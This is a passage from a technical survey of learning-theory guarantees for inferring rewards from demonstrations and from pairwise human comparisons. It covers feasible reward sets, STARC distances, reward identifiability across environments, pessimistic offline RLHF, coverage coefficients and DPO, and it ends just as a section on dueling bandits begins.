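A hundred states is very few for a task like driving. In ordinary reinforcement learning, theorists handle large state spaces by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features (a linear MDP). Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that this assumption does not help with the feasible set. If the expert's policy is unknown, any algorithm still needs at least S queries to the expert in the worst case.

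The proof uses a task with one step and two actions. The reward is θ for the first action and 0 for the second, with the same θ in every state. If the expert always takes the first action, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if the expert takes the second action in even one state, θ must be 0. A learner that has seen only the first action cannot tell these cases apart until it has checked every state, so a million states require a million queries. The problem remains even if the expert can be suboptimal by a known amount.

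Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the target is too strict, and replace the yes-or-no test with a score. The non-compatibility of a reward r is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy under r:

N(r) = max over π of V(π; r) − V(π_E; r)

The feasible set contains the rewards r whose non-compatibility N(r) is 0. In the paper's example, an expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also on offer. Two candidate rewards both give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. Neither is feasible, but the first has a non-compatibility of 0.01 and the second has a non-compatibility of 1, which matches the intuition that the first is nearly right.

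Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, has two phases:

1. It explores the environment without any reward, until it can estimate the best achievable value for whatever reward it receives later.
2. Given a candidate reward, it averages that reward over the expert's recorded runs, subtracts the result from the estimated best value, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a threshold.

The table shows how many runs the algorithm needs to estimate the non-compatibility of every reward to within ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors other than log(1/δ).

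| Setting | Expert runs | Exploration runs |
|---|---|---|
| Few states | H³SA/ε² · log(1/δ) | H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)) |
| Linear MDP with d features | H³d/ε² · log(1/δ) | H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)) |

In the first row, the amount of exploration needed has the same form as the amount needed to estimate the feasible set, but it is counted in whole runs rather than single queries. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in that setting when it has many rewards to score. The number of states does not appear in the second row. The new target therefore helps mainly in large state spaces.

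Scoring a short list of candidate rewards takes few demonstrations. By Hoeffding's inequality, (2H²/ε²) · ln(4M/δ) expert runs are enough for M candidates with values between 0 and 1 at each step. With H = 10, a thousand candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), that is 2,258 runs, regardless of the number of states. Exploration requires additional runs.

A reward with a good score is not necessarily safe to maximise. Even the zero reward gets a perfect score. In the muffin example, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the soup and 0 for the cake also has a non-compatibility of 0.01. Lazzati and colleagues consider this score correct, since the expert's choice doesn't show whether they prefer cake or soup. But a system that maximised this reward would serve soup, which the person may hate.

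Computing the score also depends on exploration. Suppose the learner has only a fixed set of records, and every record starts with the same action, so the learner can't tell where the other action leads. If it leads somewhere the candidate reward is high, the expert did badly under that reward; otherwise, the expert did well. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even infinitely many such records cannot determine the score, so for fixed data they estimate the best and worst scores consistent with the records.

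### Demonstrators who fall short

People rarely act optimally, and a single mistake can exclude r* from the feasible set. The usual remedy is to assume a known limit on how much reward the demonstrator loses by acting suboptimally. CATY-IRL achieves the same rates under this assumption. It checks how far the demonstrator's loss under r is from a known range.

Imperfect experts can also supply information that an optimal one does not. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) add several imperfect experts to an optimal one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*. If the optimal expert chooses action A over action B, the reward for A is at least as high as the reward for B, but the gap could be any size. If a second expert chooses B and is known to lose at most 0.1 in reward, the gap is at most 0.1. An imperfect expert who behaves just like the optimal one adds no information.

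Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require any demonstrator to be optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on their loss, and the method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. It scales rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions, since the limits would mean little without a fixed scale.

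A demonstrator chooses between a right action, with a true reward of 1, and a wrong one, with a true reward of 0. If they pick the right action 70% of the time, they lose 0.3 on average, and we can set that as the limit on their loss. Under a reward that puts the wrong action ahead by x, the same demonstrator loses 0.7x. That reward fits the limit as long as 0.7x ≤ 0.3, so the wrong action can be ahead by up to about 0.43. If the demonstrator is right 90% of the time and the limit is 0.1, the wrong action can be ahead by only about 0.11.

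Kim and colleagues measure what ambiguity remains by the largest loss that the truly optimal policy would suffer under any surviving reward. They prove two bounds on this gap:

- The gap is at most the smallest value of ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε, where d* is how often the optimal policy takes each action in each state, d is the same for some mixture of the demonstrators, and ε is the corresponding mixture of their limits. If the best demonstrator spends 5% of their time differently from the optimal policy (a distance of 0.1) and has a limit of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.12.
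- The gap can be small even if no demonstrator comes near the optimal policy. This requires that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator rules it out. That happens when the demonstrator is already close to their limit under a good reward, and moving to the wrong reward increases the optimal policy's lead over them.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the surviving set, as long as the declared limits are right. It is guaranteed to shrink the set if the new demonstrator spends enough time in state–action pairs not already covered. For example, if 40 pairs are already covered and the new demonstrator spends 20% of their time outside them, a limit below 0.2/40 = 0.005 is low enough. Kim and colleagues also construct data on which two standard methods, maximum-entropy estimation and learning from ranked demonstrators, remain wrong by a constant amount even when the first bound is arbitrarily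 close to zero.

The limits are hard to know because a demonstrator's loss is defined by r*, which nobody observes. If someone optimistically sets a limit of 0.1 for the demonstrator who is right 70% of the time, the method rules out the true reward, because the real loss is 0.3. Even correct limits leave some ambiguity. A reward that is equal everywhere is never ruled out, however many demonstrators there are, so Kim and colleagues need further rules for choosing among the remaining rewards.

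### A distance that tracks regret

The numerical difference between two rewards is a poor guide to how much harm it does to pick the wrong one from a set. Three columns of the café table look very different but rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a family of distances called STARC (for "standardised reward comparison") that removes such differences before comparing rewards. If the reward depends on the next state, moving reward from one outcome of an action to another changes no policy's value as long as the action's expected reward stays the same, and STARC distances remove this kind of difference too.

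A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Put each reward into a standard form. One way is to fix any policy π, compute its value function V under the reward, and replace the reward by E[ r(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) ].
2. Divide the result by its length, so that doubling all rewards makes no difference. A reward whose standard form is zero stays at zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate use half the ordinary Euclidean distance, which always lies between 0 and 1.

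In the café example, let π be the policy of always staying put. Under the first column, V is 0 at home and 10 in the café. The standard form of that column is 0, 9, 0 and −10. The third and fourth columns give the same four numbers, so the distance between any two of these three columns is zero.

The distance is useful because it bounds regret in both directions. Take two rewards r₁ and r₂ and any two policies such that r₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

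V(π₁; r₁) − V(π₂; r₁) ≤ U · ( max V(·; r₁) − min V(·; r₁) ) · d(r₁, r₂)

for a constant U that does not depend on the rewards. The left-hand side is what someone with reward r₁ loses when a system moves from π₁ to π₂ because r₂ approves. Skalse and Abate also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant L: for every pair of rewards, some such move costs at least that much. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with these two properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

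The muffin example shows how STARC distance differs from reward compatibility. With a single choice, putting a reward in standard form just means subtracting its average. The rewards (0.99, 1, 0) and (0.99, 0, 1) for muffin, cake and soup have the same non-compatibility, 0.01, but their STARC distance is 0.87. The rewards (0.99, 1, 0) and (1, 0.99, 0) are only 0.009 apart because, although they disagree on the best choice, following the wrong one loses almost no reward.

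Nobody can compute the distance from a learned reward to the true reward r* without knowing r*, so STARC distances are used to state and prove theorems. One encouraging theorem assumes that the demonstrator follows one of two standard models of noisy choice, either the entropy model used for fast rates or the Boltzmann model, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its long-run value. Under either model, with unlimited data, every reward that fits the behaviour has a STARC distance of zero from r* and therefore ranks all policies correctly.

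A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes makes mistakes. Except in a world with one state and two actions, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently, so optimal behaviour can't distinguish them. The frequency of a mistake shows how much reward it loses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if someone picks A over B 73% of the time, the reward for A is 1 higher than for B, whereas someone who always picks A reveals only that A is at least as good. This advantage depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula, and people's mistakes follow it only roughly.

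### When the world changes

The encouraging result also assumes that the system will act in the environment where it learned. Skalse and Abate prove that no similar guarantee holds if the environment changes. If the transition probabilities differ in even one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next.

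A driver deciding whether to overtake shows how this can happen. On a dry road, overtaking goes smoothly 90% of the time and ends in a near miss the other 10%. Not overtaking is worth 0. The driver's true reward is 2 for a smooth pass and −8 for a near miss, so overtaking is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 on average, and the driver overtakes 73% of the time. A reward of 0 for a smooth pass and 10 for a near miss also makes overtaking worth 1, so it predicts the same behaviour. On an icy road where half of all attempts end in a near miss, overtaking is worth −3 under the true reward and 5 under the second. A system that learned the second reward would overtake as often as possible on ice.

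A small change is enough. For any number k, a reward of 2 − k for a smooth pass and −8 + 9k for a near miss fits the dry-road behaviour. If the chance of a smooth pass falls from 90% to 89%, overtaking becomes worth 0.9 + 0.1k, which is 100.9 when k = 1,000 and −99.1 when k = −1,000.

The worst case requires very large rewards, such as the −998 and 8,992 in the example with k = 1,000. If all rewards had to lie between −10 and 10, shifting 1% of the probability could change the value of overtaking by at most 0.2. The theorem does not limit the size of rewards, but a learning method biased towards small rewards would avoid the most extreme cases. Such a method could still choose the wrong reward. For example, a reward of 1 for both outcomes is smaller than the true one and also fits the dry-road behaviour, but it makes overtaking worth 1 on the icy road, where its true value is −3.

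Lowering the discount factor in the café example from 0.9 to 0.5 separates two rewards that were indistinguishable before. Under the reward in the first column, walking to the café and staying there is worth 1, so it still beats staying at home. Under the reward in the fourth column, it is worth −18 + 3 = −15, so a system that had learned this reward would stay at home. With the new discount factor, the shaping terms no longer cancel from one step to the next, and each visit to a state adds a multiple of (0.9 − 0.5) · Φ.

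If the system has data only from the old environment, it needs a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing rules into three groups. Some methods take any feasible reward. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, which tends to be overcautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss, and prove that planning with the centre point of a bounded part of the feasible set does this. They also found that the usual way of averaging, with equal weight on all rewards between −1 and 1, makes some expert policies more probable than others before any data arrive. Averaging is a sensible default, but it does not bound the loss under r*.

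### Demonstrations in several environments

The other option is to watch the person somewhere else as well. On a wet road where 80% of attempts go smoothly, the driver in the example overtakes half the time, which means that overtaking is worth 0 there. With X for a smooth pass and Y for a near miss, the two roads give

0.9X + 0.1Y = 1 and 0.8X + 0.2Y = 0

The only solution is X = 2 and Y = −8, the true reward. If a third outcome were possible, two roads would not be enough to determine the reward.

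Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if a demonstrator follows the entropy model and the reward depends only on the state and the action, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. Demonstrations under two different discount factors also work, though it is hard to see how one would get a person to adopt a second discount factor.

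*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses potential shaping to explain when two environments are "sufficiently different". The behaviour in each environment determines the reward up to potential shaping, so a wrong reward can fit the behaviour in both only if a shaping term from the first environment equals one from the second. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition formally, requiring that the two terms can be equal only when they are constant functions.

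The café example meets this condition if the path in the second environment is so slippery that walking succeeds only half the time. Let h and c be the values of Φ at home and in the café. Both values must be the same in the two environments, because otherwise the rewards for staying put would differ. The shaping then adds 0.9c − h to the reward for walking to the café in the first environment and 0.45c − 0.55h in the second. These are equal only if h = c, in which case the shaping adds the same constant to every reward and changes no decision. But suppose there were also a park, and the chance of reaching it from any given place by any given action were the same in both environments. A shaping that involved only the park would then change the rewards in both environments by the same amounts, so comparing the two would not rule it out.

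Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. With finite data, the accuracy of the recovered reward depends on how different the environments are. Suppose the estimated value of overtaking on the wet road is off by 0.1. The equations then give −7.1 for a near miss instead of −8. If the second road had 89% smooth passes instead, it would still identify the reward in theory, but the same error would turn −8 into +1.

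In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner request demonstrations in whichever environment from a fixed list is likely to be most informative. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain, as with a driving simulator whose road conditions can be adjusted. The reward is linear in known features, and the demonstrator follows the entropy model with a known level of randomness.

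An environment provides information about an aspect of the reward to the extent that the best policy there would change if that aspect changed. If the policy would not change, no number of demonstrations in that environment can help estimate that aspect. In a warm-up phase, the method cycles through all the environments until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. After that, it always picks the environment that provides the most information about the aspects that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

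For n rounds with m demonstrations each, Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in the worst environment on the list is at most of order

d⋆ · d_U / (nm)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the listed environments can reveal between them, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The bound requires that the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and that m is not too large. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For a learner that just keeps cycling, the analysis guarantees only a bound that grows with the number of environments. As with Zhou and colleagues' fast rate, the loss here is measured in the penalised objective, not in true reward alone.

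For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term that shrinks only with a better list, not with more data. This term covers aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the listed environments reveal. For example, if collisions are impossible on all the available roads, demonstrations on those roads cannot show how much the driver wants to avoid one.

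Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts. In one experiment, they used sets of 100 random 49-square mazes and rewarded the expert for reaching one of three goals. Active selection without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling reached with 100. Of these two versions of active selection, the theorems cover only the one with the warm-up, which caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

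In another experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the learner ten varied environments and 100 demonstrations, then tested it in 1,000 unseen environments. The worst-case loss was 0.136 for the full method, 0.126 without the warm-up and 0.196 for cycling. Learning a reward in just one environment gave a loss of 0.244, which was worse than the 0.200 from cloning the expert's behaviour there. Active selection gained much less over cycling when all ten environments were about equally different from one another, with losses of 0.029 for both active versions and 0.032 for cycling.

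In the maze experiment, active selection often chose mazes in which walls blocked the way to every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

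## Guarantees for a reward model fitted to recorded comparisons

Unlike demonstrations, comparisons can cover outcomes that a person would never bring about, such as a collision, because the person only has to watch two recordings and pick the better one. But somebody has to decide which outcomes to compare, and in what theorists call the offline setting, the learner works from a fixed set of recorded comparisons and cannot collect more.

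### From choices to a reward

Much of the theory builds on *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). The learner has n records, each with a prompt x, two responses and a person's choice between them. The paper assumes that the true reward for a response y is linear in d known features, r*(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y). For a language model, the features are usually the inputs to the network's last layer. The feature vector φ(x, y) has Euclidean norm at most L and the weight vector θ* has norm at most B, so rewards lie between −LB and LB.

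Under the Bradley–Terry model, any candidate weights θ give a probability to every recorded choice. The learner picks the weights that make the whole record most probable:

θ̂ = the θ that maximises Σ ln sigmoid( θ·(φ(winner) − φ(loser)) )

With a single pair of responses, the function reaches its maximum when the difference in reward equals ln(wins/losses). With many pairs, no such formula exists, but the function is concave, so a search can still find the maximum.

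The likelihood depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same number to every response's reward doesn't change it. Gaps in the comparisons are more serious. Suppose each response has its own weight, and raters compared polite answers only with polite ones and blunt answers only with blunt ones. Then no amount of such data can determine whether the polite answers are better than the blunt ones. Shared features can fill such gaps, provided the linear model is right.

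Raters often rank several responses at once. To train InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the reward model to them. Zhu and colleagues prove that this estimate converges too, although fitting each ranking as a whole gives a more precise one in large samples.

### Small errors where the data made comparisons

Let zᵢ be the features of the first response in comparison i minus those of the second. When the comparisons vary every feature, the main estimation result of Zhu and colleagues is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

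‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · κ · √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ), where ‖v‖_Σ = √( average of (v·zᵢ)² over the n comparisons )

C is an unspecified constant, and κ depends on the range of rewards. If some features never vary, the bound needs a small extra term.

The norm on the left is weighted by the data. If v is the error in the weights, v·zᵢ is the error in the predicted reward difference for comparison i, so ‖v‖_Σ is the typical error over the pairs that people compared. If a feature was the same for both items in every pair, an error in its weight adds nothing to this norm.

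Suppose the two answers differ in accuracy in only 1% of comparisons, by one unit each time, and those pairs differ in nothing else. An error of 1 in the weight on accuracy then adds only 0.1 to the norm. The bound on that weight is ten times looser than for a feature that differs by one unit in every comparison, and making it equally tight takes a hundred times as much data.

The proof compares the slope of the log-likelihood with its curvature. With unlimited data, the slope at θ* would be zero. Randomness in people's answers makes the slope nonzero, by an amount of order √(d/n), and this shifts the maximum further when the curve is flatter. The error is therefore multiplied by κ, the reciprocal of the smallest curvature a comparison can contribute.

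### The cost of a wide reward range

In this result, the number of comparisons needed for a given error grows with κ², where κ = 2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB). Raising LB from 1 to 5 raises κ from about 5.1 to 150.4, which multiplies the number of comparisons by about 875.

The proof supports only a weaker bound. Rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB, so the proof uses 2LB in place of LB. With 2LB, the same change in range multiplies the number of comparisons by about 5.3 million. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) also quotes the result with the larger exponent.

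This happens because lopsided choices carry little information. If two responses differ in reward by 10, the worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. If they differ by 9, it wins about once in 8,100. In a thousand such comparisons, the worse response will usually never win in either case, so a learner cannot tell a difference of 9 from a difference of 10.

The factor is a worst case, since it allows for every comparison being that lopsided. A dataset of close comparisons should do much better. But developers cannot remove the problem by rescaling the rewards, because a reward difference of 1 always means a 73% preference in the Bradley–Terry model. The range of rewards is wide whenever people agree almost unanimously about some pairs, as they presumably do when one of the two answers is dangerous.

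### Pessimism

A reward model that is accurate on typical comparisons can still produce a bad policy, because the policy search favours responses that the model overrates. Zhu and colleagues guard against this with pessimism, which marks down options that the data cover poorly:

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence region from all the weights within a distance f of θ̂ in the data-weighted norm, where f is the right-hand side of the error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, this region contains θ*.
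3. For each policy, find the lowest value that any weights in the region give it.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Step 3 has a closed form. Let φ̄(π) be the average features of the responses that π produces. The lowest value is

θ̂·(φ̄(π) − v) − f · ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_Σ⁻¹

The second term is the penalty. The norm ‖u‖_Σ⁻¹ = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), where Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ, is large when few comparisons varied the features in the direction u. In the accuracy example, the norm is 10 for a one-unit change in accuracy. The vector v is a reference point, which is needed because comparisons reveal only differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

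For the resulting policy π̂, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π*; r*) − V(π̂; r*) ≤ 2f · ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_Σ⁻¹

If the region contains θ*, the true value of π̂ is at least its lowest value over the region, when both are measured from the same reference point. That lowest value is at least the lowest value of π*, because the algorithm chooses the policy whose lowest value is greatest. So the loss cannot exceed the gap between the true and lowest values of π*, which is at most twice the penalty.

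The bound therefore depends on how well the data cover the best policy, not on how well they cover the alternatives. It also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data cover the best policy poorly, π̂ still does nearly as well as the best policy that they cover well.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If the coverage term is at most Λ and n is large enough, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order Λ√(d/n). Pessimism therefore has the best possible dependence on coverage, the number of features and the number of comparisons. But the hard cases in this proof use a small reward range, so the proof does not show that the exponential factor in κ is unavoidable.

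### Four responses and one unlucky answer

Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which plain maximum likelihood never recovers. It has one prompt with four possible responses, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward after the unlucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
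| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dataset compares a₁ with a₂ in all but one of the n records, and a₂ with a₃ in the remaining one. Since a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, the learner estimates that feature's weight very accurately. Its only evidence about the first feature is the single comparison between a₂ and a₃.

Since a₂ is worse than a₃ by 1, it wins that comparison about 27% of the time. When a₂ wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on the first feature grows, so the fitted weight increases until the limit on the weights (B = 2) stops it at about 1.36. The last column of the table shows the resulting rewards for large n. A policy that maximises these rewards picks a₁ and loses 1 compared with a₄. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 at every sample size, and for large n it is about 0.27.

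The mistake has little effect on the data-weighted norm. The weight on the first feature is off by 2.36, but only one of the n comparisons involves that feature, so the error adds 2.36/√n to the norm, or 0.024 at n = 10,000. By the measure in the estimation theorem, the learned reward is converging to the truth.

Pessimism avoids this problem. With a₃ as the reference point, its lowest value is exactly 0. Whenever the region contains θ*, the lowest values of a₁ and a₂ are negative because their true rewards are negative, so the algorithm picks neither. It may at first pick a₃, which loses only 0.1 in reward. The penalty on a₄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and once it is small enough, the algorithm switches to a₄. Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast between the two methods in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons.

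The example depends on a dataset that becomes more lopsided as it grows. If the comparison between a₂ and a₃ kept a 1% share, 10,000 records would include 100 of them. The chance that a₂ won at least half of those would be below 1 in 40,000, and maximum likelihood would avoid a₁ and a₂ without pessimism. The theorem therefore shows that maximum likelihood can fail on a large dataset when a decisive comparison stays rare, not that it fails under a fixed way of sampling pairs. This is a realistic worry for language models, which can produce so many kinds of response that even a huge dataset will contain some of them only once.

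### Covering one good policy or all of them

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, express coverage in terms that suit language models. If the responses in the dataset come from a reference policy π_ref, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = E[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π

A higher coefficient means worse coverage. If the reference model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a policy that always gives that answer has a coefficient of 100. A policy that always produces an odd string with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model has a coefficient of a billion.

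With a single-policy guarantee, the number of comparisons needed to do nearly as well as the excellent policy depends on that policy's coefficient, which is 100. With an all-policy guarantee, it depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the search might consider, which here is at least a billion. Pessimistic methods typically achieve the single-policy guarantee. Methods that treat the learned reward as accurate typically achieve only the all-policy guarantee, because the model could overestimate the odd string's reward. Huang and colleagues prove that the usual KL penalty is too weak to close this gap.

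### Comparing whole runs

In many tasks people compare whole runs, such as two drives or two long conversations. Zhan and colleagues analyse this case with a general class of reward functions, which need not be linear and may depend on the whole run. Their confidence region contains every reward function that fits the recorded choices almost as well as the best-fitting one. The learner then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage, across these reward functions, over a reference, usually the behaviour that produced the data.

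If r* belongs to the class and n is the number of comparisons, the loss relative to any target policy is at most of order

C · κ · √( ln(|R|/δ) / n )

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, or a similar measure of size for infinite classes. The coverage coefficient C takes the worst candidate in the class. It divides that candidate's average error when comparing the target with the reference by its typical error on the recorded pairs. If the target is the reference itself, C is zero, so the guarantee includes doing no worse than the behaviour in the data.

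Both C and κ can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For κ, this is because longer runs have a wider range of possible total rewards. If each step can earn up to 1 point, a ten-step run can earn up to 10, and κ² is about 19 million times larger than for a single step.

C can be large because the probability ratios at each step multiply. Suppose the target policy always takes an action that the data include half the time. The ratio is 2 at each step, so a run of 20 such actions is 2²⁰ times, or more than a million times, as likely under the target policy as in the data. When the reward class is rich enough, C is as large as the square root of this ratio.

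Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough in general, even if the true reward is just a sum over steps. Suppose half the recorded meals are soup followed by fish, and the other half are salad followed by steak. Every step is well covered, but the comparisons show only which of the two combinations people prefer. No number of them will determine whether soup followed by steak would be better still. Based on this result, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls coverage of whole runs essential and describes learning from recorded preferences as strictly harder than learning from recorded rewards.

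Ren and Xie (2026) narrow that conclusion in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, proving that per-step coverage is enough under four conditions. Rewards must add up over steps. All the recorded runs must come from one policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. The learner's class of candidate rewards must contain the true reward, and its class of value functions must be rich enough to represent a step of planning under any candidate reward. The loss is then at most of order H²√(C/n), where H is the number of steps and C is now the per-step ratio for the best policy.

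The second condition rules out the meal example. If diners chose the main course without regard to the starter, all four combinations would appear in the data, and errors about the two courses could no longer cancel. The condition is plausible when a single program generated all the runs, but less so when the runs come from many people with different habits. The bound also leaves out factors that depend on the Bradley–Terry model over the whole range of total rewards, so lopsided comparisons remain a problem.

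The requirement that rewards add up also matters. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a run succeeds only if every step is right, as in a mathematical proof. Even when each run carries a success label and per-step coverage is at most 2, the number of runs needed can double with each extra step. For 30 steps, their bound implies that no learner can guarantee an expected loss below 1/8 with fewer than about 268 million labelled runs. In the hard case, almost every recorded run fails, and a failure label gives very little information about which steps were wrong, to which comparing two failed runs would add nothing.

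Asking about single actions avoids some of these problems. Zhan and colleagues show that per-step coverage is enough if the best action is usually clearly better than the next best. The relevant range is also smaller, because it measures how much one action can matter rather than the total reward for a run. But the theorem assumes that people judge each action by what would follow if the system acted optimally from then on. A passenger can tell which of two drives was more comfortable far more easily than they can judge whether changing lanes now would lead to a better journey.

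### Do the conditions hold for language models?

Most analyses of language models treat a whole response as a single action, which removes the steps but makes the set of actions enormous. Coverage ratios over text can grow quickly. If a new policy makes each of the 500 tokens in a response 2% more probable, the response becomes about 20,000 times more probable.

The coverage requirement can be much easier to meet when coverage is measured through features, since comparisons between other responses may already have tested the same features. This again assumes that the features are fixed and the reward is linear in them, but developers usually train the whole network. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

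Pessimism is also hard to implement at this scale. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, and the planning step in Zhan and colleagues' method is computationally hard in general. Many developers have instead simplified the procedure with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that doesn't use a separate reward model.

DPO starts from the KL-penalised objective in the first section. For any reward r, the policy that maximises it is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

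r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts the rest into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and searches directly for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. DPO is therefore maximum likelihood estimation with the reward written in terms of the policy, and the likelihood still doesn't constrain what people never compared.

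For example, suppose the data compare only two responses, and the likelihood is highest when the first is three times as probable as the second. A policy can achieve this with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, or with 0.0075 and 0.0025 and the remaining 0.99 on a third response that is absent from the data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes more generally that DPO's solution can be arbitrary on responses outside the data. A trained model's behaviour on those responses depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem does not cover.

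*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO has no performance guarantee unless the data cover all the responses a policy might produce. The same is true of IPO, a related method, even when it reaches the lowest possible error on the distribution that produced the data. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model has an advantage because it applies the KL penalty to responses that the new policy generates, so the policy cannot move to responses that the reference model would never give.

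Huang and colleagues repair DPO by replacing its logarithm with a function that penalises departures from the reference model more heavily. This one-line change has the effect of pessimism, and the resulting method, χPO, achieves a single-policy guarantee without an explicit confidence region. They also prove that no method can achieve such a guarantee for general preferences, which need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

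No algorithm can extract information that the records lack. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for every learner, including DPO, that is limited to n comparisons between responses from the starting model. In the worst case, the KL divergence between the target policy and the learned one is at least of order C/n, where C is the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling that depends on the number of features. In the paper's construction, C grows like exp(R), where R limits how far the target's weights can be from those of the starting model. The value of exp(R) is about 150 for R = 5 and about 22,000 for R = 10.

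These results show how the loss depends on coverage, but not how well any actual preference dataset covers the best policy. A developer with access to both models can estimate the coefficient C(π) for an already trained policy, though a few extreme ratios may dominate the estimate. The coefficient for the best policy can't be estimated, because nobody knows which policy that is. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* expresses doubt that a dataset fixed in advance can provide enough coverage for the most capable models.

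The indirect evidence is mixed. DPO usually works better when developers repeat it with fresh responses from the latest model. Kim, Yun and colleagues also find this in their experiments and attribute it to improved coverage. But repeated DPO typically uses an explicit preference model to label the new responses, and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found in controlled experiments that this model was a key reason for the improvement.

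Zhang then trained such a model separately and used its predicted probabilities to guide training without the repeated rounds. The method performed about as well as repeated DPO and took about 42% less training time. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which concerns the worst case and a learner that has only the comparisons. Zhang's preference model is built on language models, which may already have learned a good deal from ordinary text about which answers people prefer.

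## Guarantees for learning while asking for comparisons

No method of analysis can fill the gaps in a fixed set of comparisons, but a learner that chooses its own questions can try to. In this online setting, the learner runs two behaviours, asks a person which was better, updates its estimate of the reward, and uses the new estimate to pick the next two. Because the learner acts while it learns, most of the theorems bound its regret.

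### Dueling bandits

The simplest case has no states and no runs, only K options to choose between. In 2009, Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, used the example of a search engine with K built-in ranking methods. For each query it mixes the results of two methods, and the user's clicks show which one they prefer. If b* is the best option, it beats option b with probability 1/2 + ε(b*, b). When the learner shows options b and b′ in each of T rounds, its regret is one of these two sums over the rounds:

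strong regret = Σ [ ε(b*, b) + ε(b*, b′) ]

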